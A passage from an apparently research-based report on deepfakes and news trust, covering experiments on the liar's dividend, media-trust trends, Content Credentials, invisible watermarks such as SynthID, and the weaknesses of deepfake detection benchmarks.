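Additional recordings can restore some of it. With f at 10%, two independent videos raise the probability of the bribe to 86%, and three raise it to 97%. But extra videos help only if they come from different people, because one forger can make three as easily as one. A signed record of a file's origin could also help by making a convincing fake harder to produce.

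*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on evidence at the International Criminal Court, describes a similar argument, made without numbers, by the philosopher Don Fallis. He argues that deepfakes threaten knowledge by weakening ordinary trust in recordings as well as by adding falsehoods. Rini's idea of recordings as an "epistemic backstop" suggests that this loss of trust also affects how people behave. An official who expects a tape to leave the public 93% sure of a bribe has a strong reason not to take one, but might take the risk if the public would be only 56% sure.

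Some people instead judge a recording by whether its story fits their political views. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a supposed recording of Sudan's General al-Burhan talking to a deputy, and accused the general of orchestrating an attack on civilians. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the comments on the post and found that only 10.3% raised the possibility of AI. Commenters generally distrusted the post, but mostly because its story conflicted with their political views. Some believed the recording and explained it in a way that suited their views. Better forgeries would change little for such people, because the recording itself had little influence on them.

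### What people trust after seeing a deepfake

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) cites an early experiment on this question with 2,005 people in Britain. The experiment used a 2018 deepfake in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. A split screen later in the video revealed that the actor Jordan Peele was supplying the words. One group watched the whole video, and the other two watched clips of 4 or 26 seconds that ended before the reveal.

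About 15% of people who saw the short clip and 16% of those who saw the longer one believed that Obama had insulted Trump, compared with 17% of those who saw the full video. But the clips left more people unsure (35% and 37%, compared with 28%), and people who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media, by about 0.18 points on a four-point scale.

This experiment found only a tiny effect, though it is often cited as evidence that deepfakes reduce trust. The clips made about 8 or 9 in every 100 people unsure, and that uncertainty lowered average trust by 0.015 points. The researchers found no other effect on trust. They also had no group that saw no deepfake for comparison, so the explanation in the full video may have reassured people more than the clips unsettled them.

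Later experiments tested how people respond to learning that they have been fooled. In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025) gave 951 Germans a real or fake news item as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. Participants rated the credibility of media before and after the researchers revealed whether the item was fake. Ratings fell among people who learned that their item was fake, whatever the format, but not among those whose item was real. Both groups became less confident that they could tell real news from fake.

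A deepfake can also affect the genuine news that appears near it. Social media users normally find news from reliable sources more credible and share it more. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Miotto, Priante and Li, 2025) reports an online experiment in which highly plausible deepfakes weakened this advantage, especially when the platform labelled them as deepfakes. In a separate analysis of observational data, such measures did not reduce engagement with the deepfakes themselves. By labelling deepfakes, a platform could therefore make users warier of reliable news without making the fakes less popular.

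People may lose trust in news without seeing a fake. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) tested short lessons about generative AI, measuring both discernment and the tendency to call news false. It found that information about the technology made news less believable. Bayes' rule predicts this result if the lessons raised people's estimate of f.

### Genuine photographs under suspicion

Many people already doubt real news photographs. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 British adults read a real article about protests in California. The article came from The Conversation, a news site that publishes work by academics. Some participants saw the original agency photograph, with or without its credit. Others saw a closely matched AI image, with or without a label. Participants could request the site's weekly newsletter, and then said whether they thought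 the image was AI-generated.

| Image | Said it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Genuine photograph with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without a credit or label, people were about as likely to call the real photograph AI-generated as the synthetic one, so they could barely tell the two apart. The question offered no "unsure" option, so some of the 47% were presumably guessing. The newsletter figures did not differ significantly, and the experiment was large enough to rule out average effects of more than about 8 percentage points.

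Whether people believed the image was AI-generated affected their responses more than whether it actually was. Those who believed it was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter and thought less of the site, even when the photograph was genuine. If that belief caused the difference, other people's fakes harm real photojournalism.

But the cause could run the other way. Adena and colleagues asked about the image after participants had chosen whether to request the newsletter, and those who disliked the site may have been readier to call its photograph fake. To address this, the researchers looked at people who believed an image was AI-generated because of a randomly assigned label. These people did rate the site lower, but the estimated effect on newsletter requests was too imprecise to interpret. The labels also appeared only on AI images, so this method reveals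 little about the more worrying case, in which readers wrongly suspect a genuine photograph.

### The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment

Most experiments measure what people say in a survey. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, also tracked what newspaper readers did over the following months. They worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily with about 285,000 online subscribers. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper.

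Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the paper invited readers to take a quiz, by email to subscribers and through a pop-up window on its website. Of the 17,199 people who took part, 94% were subscribers. Half of the participants saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The other half saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to say which country each was taken in.

Participants answered 28% of questions correctly on the AI quiz and 88% on the geography quiz, and rated the quizzes' difficulty at 4.7 and 1.5 out of 6, respectively. Readers who took the AI quiz therefore learned mainly that they could not tell the difference.

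| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz compared with the geography quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up 0.3 standard deviations |
| Trust in news, combined index | Down 0.1 standard deviations |
| Daily visits to the paper's digital pages, first three days | Up 2.5% |
| Subscribers retained after five months | Up 1.1 percentage points |

The quiz lowered trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, as well as in the public broadcasters, the tabloid *Bild*, and social media, by about 0.05 standard deviations each. Readers rated their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at about 2.9 out of 3, and that rating fell by only 0.02 points.

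The researchers could link about 6,000 participants to their browsing and subscription records. The extra visits averaged 0.11 a day over the first three days, on a base of about 4.7, and were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after the first five days. The effect on subscriptions grew over time. It was not significant after two months, but after five, roughly 3% of the AI-quiz group had cancelled, compared with 4% of the others. Campante and colleagues estimate that an effect of this size would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

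It is surprising that a four-minute quiz could affect cancellations months later, and the result rests on a few dozen subscribers. The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. The effects were similar when they compared the AI-quiz group with subscribers who took no quiz. Among people who took the geography quiz, those who found it hard did not visit more or cancel less, so struggling with a quiz does not seem to be enough to produce the effects.

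A February 2026 survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no effect on concern or on trust in any outlet. The change in attitudes may therefore be temporary, or specific to the original participants. Campante and colleagues have also registered a larger trial, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), which divides about 150,000 subscribers into three groups. One group receives an article and quiz about spotting deepfake videos, another receives a link to an ordinary article, and the third receives nothing. The registration does not include results.

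### How demand can rise while trust falls

Campante and colleagues use a model to explain how readers can trust a newspaper less and use it more. In the model, people want accurate information and choose between outlets. AI makes every outlet less reliable, but outlets that can check material lose less reliability than the rest. A good newspaper's advantage over its competitors therefore grows even as it becomes less reliable, which gives readers more reason to use it.

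The bribery example shows how this could happen. Suppose a newspaper publishes every genuine video it receives and catches nine out of ten fakes. A fake is then a tenth as likely to appear in the paper as on social media.

| Chance of a convincing fake | Belief after seeing the video on social media | Belief after seeing it in the newspaper | Newspaper's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.6% | 99.2% | 6.6 points |
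| 10% | 55.6% | 92.6% | 37.0 points |

When fakes become more common, a sensible reader's trust in the newspaper's video falls slightly, from 99.2% to 92.6%. But the newspaper becomes more useful to that reader, because the social media video now leaves the reader close to undecided, and checking the newspaper settles the question.

This works only if the newspaper catches fakes and readers know that it does. If it catches none, its videos are no more convincing than anyone else's. Readers also have to be sure that a report comes from the newspaper, and forgers make this harder when they copy the logos of the BBC or France Télévisions.

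The benefit may not extend to people without a newspaper they already trust. In the experiment, the extra visits came from heavy readers. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, did not visit more, although their concern about misinformation rose just as much. Only 1,004 participants were not subscribers. The quiz also did not increase how much people said they would pay for news. Someone who relies on social media and distrusts every established outlet could respond to the same quiz by trusting all sources less, without reading any more news.

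Smaller outlets may not be able to afford to check material for fakes. If demand moves toward newspapers with verification teams, local papers without them may lose some readers, even if they have never published a fake.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend". They argued that once the public knows convincing deepfakes exist, people can benefit from calling authentic evidence fake. Liars can do this without making a deepfake themselves. Public warnings about deepfakes may also make their false denials more plausible.

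A politician's claim that a video is fake should not count for much on its own. If guilty politicians make that claim as readily as innocent ones, it is no evidence either way. It can still help the politician by reminding people how easy forgery has become, or by giving supporters a reason to stay loyal.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested both of these strategies in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In most experiments, they then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement calling the story fake. One version stressed that it was hard to know what was true, and the other blamed political opponents.

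The table shows how much each statement raised support for the politician, compared with silence, in the two experiments that used both text and video. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Statement | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Blaming opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

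For text, a single statement produced substantial gains. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Supporters of the other party also softened, but when the statement blamed opponents, they softened less than the politician's own side.

The strategy worked well against written reports but mostly failed against video, although Chesney and Citron had developed their argument with deepfakes in mind. Schiff and colleagues think people found it harder to believe that someone had faked a video. They offer three possible reasons why the 2022 experiment was the one exception: it took place just after the elections, when partisan feeling was high; only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in 2021; and the two samples may have contained different kinds of people.

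It is also unclear whether claims of fakery work better than ordinary lying. One of the five experiments compared the statement about uncertainty with a plain denial and an apology. The statement raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology, but its 0.06 advantage over the plain denial was not significant. Politicians could issue plain denials long before AI existed, so these results do not establish that AI has made denial more effective. Schiff and colleagues point out, though, that even plain denials may work better now than they once did.

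The claims did not consistently make people disbelieve the scandal. In the last experiment, which had the clearest question (whether the politician "really said" the words), belief fell from 44% to about 35%. In earlier experiments with a vaguer question, belief did not change significantly compared with silence. Some participants may have supported the politician more for fighting back, without believing the denial.

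Schiff and colleagues also expected false claims of fakery to reduce trust in the media, but found no such effect when they compared the claims with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the claim than after an apology, probably because an apology confirms the media's report and so raises trust. Participants had little trust to lose, since only 23% to 33% of those who saw no denial said they trusted the media.

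### Could the dividend now extend to video?

These experiments predate the current video generators. Grohmann and colleagues ran a newer one in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Participants watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and read that the politician was allegedly drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

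On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1, compared with 3.0 for both after the apology. They were also more likely to think the video was manipulated. Schiff and colleagues may have missed such an effect partly because half of their videos were somewhat familiar to participants, whereas few Germans would have seen this footage.

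Comparing the lie with an apology favours the lie, however, because a politician who apologises for being drunk has admitted it. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so its results cannot show how much lying helped and how much confessing hurt. People's belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Like Schiff and colleagues, Grohmann and colleagues found no direct effect on trust in the media. People who thought the footage was fake did trust the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20) and does not show whether the belief or the distrust came first.

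The experiments show that false denials work against written reports and can work against unfamiliar video. They do not show that a single false denial damages trust in journalism. Nobody has tested what happens when people hear such denials every week for several years.

### False claims of fakery in 2026

In practice, politicians already use AI as an excuse for embarrassing videos. In early 2026, a TikTok video appeared to show a Nigerian senator massaging a woman's feet on a private jet. The senator's media aide blamed AI in a statement. Some supporters repeated this explanation on Facebook and suspected the opposition was behind the video, while critics mocked the explanation.

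Dubawa's *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated* shows how hard it was for fact-checkers to settle the doubt that the aide had raised with one press release. The woman had deleted the video from her account. One detection tool found almost no sign of manipulation, another gave an inconclusive result, and a third could not analyse the clip. Dubawa's multimedia experts thought someone had probably filmed it with a hidden camera, and the woman reportedly wrote that the video "wasn't AI". Dubawa rated the senator's claim false but concluded only that the video was likely real.

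People can also reject genuine footage when nobody in it has anything to hide. During the 2026 war with Iran, so many AI videos circulated that people mistook a real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for a fake, according to the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*, which cites *The New York Times*. Netanyahu gained nothing from the mistake, so it was a harm caused by the fakes rather than a liar's dividend. It shows that a politician can have trouble proving that a real recording is genuine.

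Governments and their supporters benefit from such doubts when footage shows repression. During protests in Iran before the war, a video showed a man sitting in the street as armed police advanced on him. *The New York Times* confirmed it was authentic, and other footage showed the scene from different angles, but government supporters dismissed it anyway. By Bayes' rule, several independent recordings should have settled the matter, but they can do so only for people willing to be persuaded.

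Similar claims can help the accused in court even if the judges don't believe them, because somebody still has to answer them. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* gives the examples of a commander who says that someone cloned the voice in a recorded order, and a state that says images of mistreated detainees are fabricated. Journalists face the same problem with less time and without a court's powers to demand evidence.

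These cases show that people use the excuse, but not how often it succeeds. Lists of false denials leave out any that fact-checkers never exposed, and several lists may include the same denial even if it fooled nobody.

### Long-run trends in trust

Trust in news was falling long before anyone could generate a convincing synthetic video. The polling company Gallup asks Americans how much they trust the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The figures below are the share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

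| Year | Share of Americans who trust the media |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 68% |
| 1998 and 1999 | 55% |
| 2020 | 40% |
| 2024 | 31% |
| 2025 | 28% |
| 2026 | 33% |

Trust in the media fell 40 points between 1972 and 2025, but 28 of those points were lost by 2020, before today's AI generators existed. The figures up to 2025 come mostly from Fortune (2025). Trust then rose in 2026, when synthetic video was better and more common than ever. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the rise mainly to Republicans. According to Fischer (2026), in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, 22% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats now trust the media. Democrats' trust had peaked at 76% in 2018. AI fakes are equally available to both parties, so they cannot explain why the parties' trust moved so differently.

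The distrust also extends beyond journalism. Saad (2026) reported in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* that Americans' average confidence in national institutions was below 30% for the fifth year in a row. An explanation of distrust in journalism based on fabricated news would have to account for this wider distrust too.

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that an average of 37% of people across 48 countries and territories said they trusted most news most of the time. That was the lowest figure since the series began in 2015, after three years at 40%. The institute links the fall to declining trust in institutions generally, political instability, and politicians' attacks on the press.

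It also points to a change in where people get their news. Only 22% trust the news they see on social media and 20% trust AI chatbots' answers, so average trust falls as people move to these sources. Suppose that 45% of people who rely on traditional outlets trust the news, as do 22% of those who rely on social media. If the social media group grows from 30% to 40% of the population, overall trust falls from about 38% to 36%, even though neither source has become less trusted.

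Fabrication may still have contributed. Concern about fake news online rose four points in 2026, to 62%, and the Reuters Institute partly attributes a rise in Western Europe to worries about deepfakes. Fear of fakes may also be one reason people trust social media so little.

The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect on trust could be. If trust follows a normal distribution and 40% of people trust the news, a fall of 0.1 standard deviations would reduce that share to about 36%. If it lasted and applied to a whole population, that fall would match the international decline in 2026. But the experiment measured trust immediately after a quiz designed to be unsettling, and the later survey found no effect.

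Trust in the most widely used news brands has held up better than trust in news overall. In the five countries where overall trust fell the most in 2026, no brand's rating fell nearly as much. This is consistent with the argument that people value a trusted outlet more as the rest of their information gets worse, though audience loyalty and habit could produce the same pattern.

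## How a file's origin can be recorded or inferred

A fact-checker can look for three kinds of evidence of a suspicious video's origin. The camera or editing program may have attached a signed record of the file's history, and an AI generator may have hidden a watermark in the picture or sound. Records and watermarks exist only if somebody added them. If neither is there, detection software can search for traces that generators tend to leave, but it can only estimate whether AI was involved.

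### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for signed records called Content Credentials. The standard relies on two common cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a number that software calculates from a file's contents, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different number. To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

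C2PA outlines how these tools would work in photojournalism. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street for a newspaper:

1. The camera calculates a hash of the picture, lists facts such as the time and the device, and signs the list. C2PA calls the signed list a manifest.
2. The photographer crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. Cropping changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The program therefore checks the camera's manifest first, then signs a new one that includes the old manifest, a note of the crop and a hash of the cropped picture.
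3. A photo editor at the newspaper brightens the picture, which adds another manifest. The newspaper's publishing system adds the last one.
4. A reader's app calculates the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. If everything matches, the app can display an icon and the picture's history.

The reader's app has only the finished picture, so it cannot check the camera's hash against the original and must rely on the editing program having done so. The history may also have gaps. If the photographer crops the picture in a program that does not support the standard, no manifest records the crop, and whoever signs the picture next implicitly vouches for the crop.

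A valid signature therefore shows who vouches for a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene is real or the caption is true. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity. A photographer could stage a scene, or point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake, and the signature would still be valid. An invented newspaper could also sign its own articles, and readers would learn only that it had published them. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns of false confidence in content marked as genuine.

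Signed records are more useful against impersonation and recycled pictures. If a broadcaster signed everything it published, viewers could check whether a clip with its logo came from that broadcaster. A signed date from 2003 would have exposed the photograph of Saddam Hussein that people passed off as Nicolás Maduro in 2026. But the person who wrote the false caption could have removed the record first, since it is only data attached to the file.

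### Why a missing record means little

Most genuine files have no Content Credentials, and platforms often remove them on upload, so their absence is only weak evidence that a file is fake. In the earlier example of the bribery video, with a 10% chance of a convincing fake, a viewer who saw the video was 56% sure that the minister took the bribe. If 5% of genuine videos carry a valid record and forgers cannot produce one, a viewer who finds no record is still 54% sure.

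If 90% of genuine videos carried a record, a missing record would lower the figure to 11%. Widespread adoption would make unsigned fakes much less convincing, but it would also discredit genuine footage from people with old phones or a reason to hide their identity. C2PA says it does not intend to create two tiers of media in which people trust unsigned files less. That may be hard to avoid if the standard succeeds, because a missing signature would cast the same doubt on genuine files as on fakes.

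C2PA lets software recover a lost record from a copy stored online. The software finds the copy by reading an invisible watermark in the picture or by calculating a fingerprint, a code that stays similar after small changes to the picture. This makes records harder to lose by accident, but somebody has to store the copy and the viewer's app has to search for it.

### Cameras, phones and newsrooms

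A photograph's record is most useful if it begins when the photographer takes the picture. According to the technology site 9to5Google, Google's Pixel 10 phones add Content Credentials to every photo taken with their built-in camera app. In May 2026, Google was also adding the credentials to videos on the Pixel 8 and later models.

Apple (2026) introduced its own system, Apple Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September. Before the launch, Apple briefed Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights organisation WITNESS. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) writes that the camera sensor signs the raw data before the data leave the hardware. The phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure, and two timestamps set the earliest and latest times the user could have taken the picture.

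The user can later send this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign the result. The user then has an ordinary, editable photo and a reference image that nobody can alter without breaking the signature. Comparing the two reveals anything the user has erased or added.

Signing at the sensor prevents software on the phone from substituting a different picture before the signature, but someone can still photograph a screen. Apple also checks whether the data look like the output of its sensors, though Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether this includes looking for pictures of screens. If a sensor's output looks sufficiently suspicious over time, Apple can revoke all the images from that sensor.

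For now, few people will have such an image of a breaking news event. Users have to turn the feature on, and it works only on the new Pro models, which start at $1,199 in the United States. At launch it was unavailable in China, and users in the European Union could view reference images but not take them.

There is less evidence about how many newsrooms sign what they publish. The Associated Press, Sony and Nikon are among C2PA's hundreds of members, according to a *Washington Post* article in the AI Incident Database, but an organisation can join without signing its pictures. Kodera (2026), in *AI Disinformation Spreading in Ukraine*, discusses the experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster and argues that C2PA's purpose is changing. People expected it to expose fakes, but as fakes become indistinguishable from real footage, its main use may be to prove that real footage is real. In Japan,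 television broadcasters cannot include C2PA records in the over-the-air signal.

### The risk to photographers and sources

A detailed history can endanger the person who made the file. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) recounts a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary filmmaker uses production software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. When she installed it, she entered her name, email address and country. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it anonymously to investigative reporters, but the record in the file could reveal who she is.

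C2PA's core standard does not require a creator's name, and identity features are optional extensions. Even without a name, a timestamp and a camera model may be enough to identify the creator if only a few people were in the room at the time.

C2PA suggests that a human rights organisation could remove details about the person who filmed a video and then sign the edited version. Viewers would have to trust the organisation rather than the unnamed witness, much as newspaper readers trust a reporter who quotes an anonymous source. This protects the witness only if the organisation receives the file safely and knows which details to remove.

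Apple's design avoids some of these risks. All reference images carry the same final Apple signature, so the signature does not identify the phone that took them, and the system does not use location to verify a picture. Gregory considers it one of the design's main strengths that a picture can be trusted without revealing who took it. The picture itself can still identify the photographer, for example by showing the view from a particular window.

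### How an invisible watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive a screenshot that discards the record attached to the file. Software can read watermarks that people cannot see.

Suppose a program uses a secret key to assign +1 or −1 to each of 10,000 pixels. It then makes the +1 pixels slightly brighter and the −1 pixels slightly darker, by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. To test a picture, a detector with the same key multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by its +1 or −1 and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative results mostly cancel. In a marked one they tend to add up to a large positive number. The expected strength of the signal, in standard deviations, is

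z = a√N / σ.

Here a is the size of the change to each pixel, N is the number of pixels, and σ is the natural variation in their brightness. If a is 1, N is 10,000 and σ is 20, then z is 5. If the detector is set to report a watermark only when z is above 3.09, it would falsely flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000 and detect about 97% of marked pictures.

If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its size, only 2,500 pixels remain and z falls to 2.5. The detector then recognises only about 28% of marked pictures, even if it can still line up the pattern. Compression that halves the watermark's change to each pixel has the same effect. Strengthening the watermark would help it survive more editing but would eventually make it visible.

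### SynthID

Google DeepMind's SynthID, the most widely used watermark of this kind, replaces the fixed pattern with two neural networks. As Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain, an encoder f adds the mark to an image x and a decoder g tries to recognise it. During training, a random edit τ, such as a crop or compression, alters both marked and unmarked images before the decoder sees them. Training adjusts the two networks to minimise the average value of

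error(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + error(g(τ(x)), unmarked),

while keeping the visible difference between x and f(x) below a set limit. The networks thus learn a mark that survives the edits they encounter in training. Google's developers tested visibility by comparing marked and unmarked versions side by side. They aimed to pick out the marked one only about half the time, as they would by guessing. Some images are harder to mark invisibly, including logos with few colours and simple drawings.

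The encoder works on a finished image, so Google can apply the same mark to the output of any generator and read it with one decoder. The mark can also carry a short message, called a payload, to distinguish between models or users. A payload that identified users would raise the same privacy problem as a signed record.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, cites Google's results for a version of SynthID that it offers to partners. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the decoder recognised 99.72% of watermarked images under the most damaging edits tested, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Google was testing its own product, and used everyday edits rather than deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive. The EBU notes that internet users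 have created tools said to remove the watermark.

Attackers may also try to forge a watermark on a genuine photograph. The photograph could then test as AI-generated, which would help a politician who wants to dismiss it.

An authentic watermark does not mean that a picture is fabricated. Apple plans to include the SynthID watermark in most images that users edit with its AI tools, depending on the edit. A real photograph of a protest could therefore test positive for the watermark because its owner used AI to remove a lamp post.

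### Watermarks in text

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating a probability for each possible next word and choosing one. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* describes SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that changes only how the word is chosen. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) report that it preserves text quality and that its detector does not need access to the model.

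The method is fairly elaborate, but a simpler scheme illustrates the principle. Suppose a secret key marks half of all words as "favoured" at each position, and the model chooses favoured words slightly more often, so that they make up 60% of its text instead of the usual 50% or so. In a 400-word article, that difference is 4 standard deviations, which is strong evidence that the text is marked. If someone rewrites half of the words, the share falls to about 55% and the difference to 2 standard deviations. The difference is also only 2 standard deviations in a 100-word post with 60% favoured words.

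News writing may be particularly hard to watermark because facts leave little choice of words. After "Prime Minister Keir", the model has to write "Starmer", whether or not the watermark favours that word.

Text watermarks came into wider use in 2026, partly because of European law. Masnick was discussing Anthropic's version by August, and OpenAI announced in October that it was extending its marking to text in the European Union. Propagandists can avoid these watermarks by running a model that doesn't add them, and CopyCop's operators apparently run their own models.

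### What a clean result means

Tarre (2026) reports in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026. On 6 October, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone. Rijo reports that the site covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and that people make about a million verification requests a day across Google's services.

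Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as other partners that are joining. Even so, the website says it is not a general AI detector. A check may find no mark in a file because its generator does not use SynthID, the file was made before its generator adopted the system, or editing has weakened the mark. A check of the copy of the Gordon's Bay wave video on Threads, for example, found no mark.

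OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses both Content Credentials and SynthID for images. Content Credentials, which are signed records, contain more information, while SynthID, a watermark, is more likely to survive a screenshot or a change of file format. OpenAI's public checking tool looks for both, and since July it has also checked audio. If it finds neither, the file may still have been made with OpenAI's products or, according to OpenAI's guidance for developers, with another company's generator.

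Usage limits also matter to fact-checkers, who may need to check hundreds of files. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives a daily limit of about ten images and ten videos, and the SynthID Detector website bans automated bulk checks.

### How detection software learns

Developers build detection software to recognise AI output that carries no record or watermark. They train a classifier on labelled examples of genuine and AI-made files. The classifier gives each example a score, and training adjusts its internal settings to reduce the number of mistakes. The developers then choose a threshold score above which the software labels a file AI-generated. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but produces more false alarms.

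Clues to an image's origin may be invisible to people. According to InfoQ (2026), Google's Content Detection API, a service for businesses, analyses small pixel errors, noise patterns and unusual frequencies in an image. It covers images from Google's own models and from other companies' popular models.

Training doesn't specify which differences between fake and genuine pictures matter, so the classifier may learn irrelevant ones. If all the fakes in a training set are small, heavily compressed files and all the genuine pictures are large and sharp, the classifier can score well by measuring file quality. It will then misclassify genuine pictures that someone has compressed. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that differences in compression and resolution distorted the results of GenImage, a benchmark with millions of images.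 Simple changes in quality also defeated most open-source detectors in another benchmark.

New generators also make detection difficult because they leave different traces from older ones. Older face generators often used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Many newer generators use diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a picture. *μFlow* (2026) reports tests in which detectors trained on GAN images did poorly on images from diffusion models.

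### Recent benchmarks

Detectors do much worse on fakes from social media than on standard test sets. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* describes Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024. On this collection, open-source detectors lost roughly half of their AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so a nearly perfect detector that loses half its score is about as good as guessing. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the commercial products performed markedly worse than their makers advertised.

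Newer benchmarks have not reversed this pattern. *DF26* (2026) uses seven modern generators and contains 2,691 videos in three public-speaking settings, a common format for fabricated political statements. Leading visual detectors did substantially worse on videos from these generators, and some scored close to chance.

People also struggled, correctly identifying 52.6% of the *DF26* fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of those in two other recent collections. Their accuracy on genuine videos was similar across all three, so they were worse at telling the newer fakes from genuine videos.

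Developers can restore some of a detector's accuracy by retraining it. *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026) tested a detector on face images from eight recent generators. It recognised an average of 96.2% of the fakes after adapting to ten examples, and 99.6% after 100. However, every image in that test was fake, so a program that called everything fake would have scored 100%. Developers also need examples from a new generator before they can retrain, which gives its first users an advantage.

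A detector that scores well on older test sets may not work well in a newsroom. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) says that benchmark scores keep rising without a matching improvement on real-world fakes, and cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress to shortcut learning. Several of these papers promote new detectors, which gives the researchers behind them a reason to emphasise the failures of existing ones. But researchers using quite different datasets have found the same weakness.

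### When most alarms are false

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 videos, of which 2% are AI-made. Its detector flags 95% of the AI-made videos (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would then flag 19,000 AI-made videos and 49,000 others, so about 72% of its flags would be false alarms.

- Of the 20,000 AI-made videos, it flags 19,000.
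- Of the 980,000 other videos, it flags 49,000.
- Of the 68,000 videos it flags, only 28% are AI-made.

If the platform labelled every flagged video as AI-generated, almost three in four labels would be wrong. Each mistaken label would also give people a reason to reject genuine footage. The detector is much more reliable when it does not flag a video, since only about 0.1% of unflagged videos are AI-made. This is partly because only 2% of all the videos are AI-made.

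The next table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. The third row covers the case where half of the AI-made videos carry a watermark and a decoder recognises 99% of those.

| Method | Videos flagged | Share of flagged videos that are AI-made | AI-made videos missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 95% sensitivity and 5% false alarms | 68,000 | 28% | 1,000 |
| Same detector on a new generator, with sensitivity down to 60% | 61,000 | 20% | 8,000 |
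| Watermark decoder with 0.1% false alarms | About 10,900 | 91% | About 10,100 |

The watermark decoder wrongly flags far fewer real videos than the detector does, but it misses about half of the AI-made ones because they have no watermark. A platform could automatically label videos that have a watermark and use a detector's score only to choose videos for a person to examine.

If a fact-checker runs the same detector only on suspicious videos, and half of those are AI-made, 95% of its alarms are correct. Running a second detector on the 68,000 flagged videos would raise the share of correct alarms from 28% to 88%, provided that it was equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. However, detectors trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

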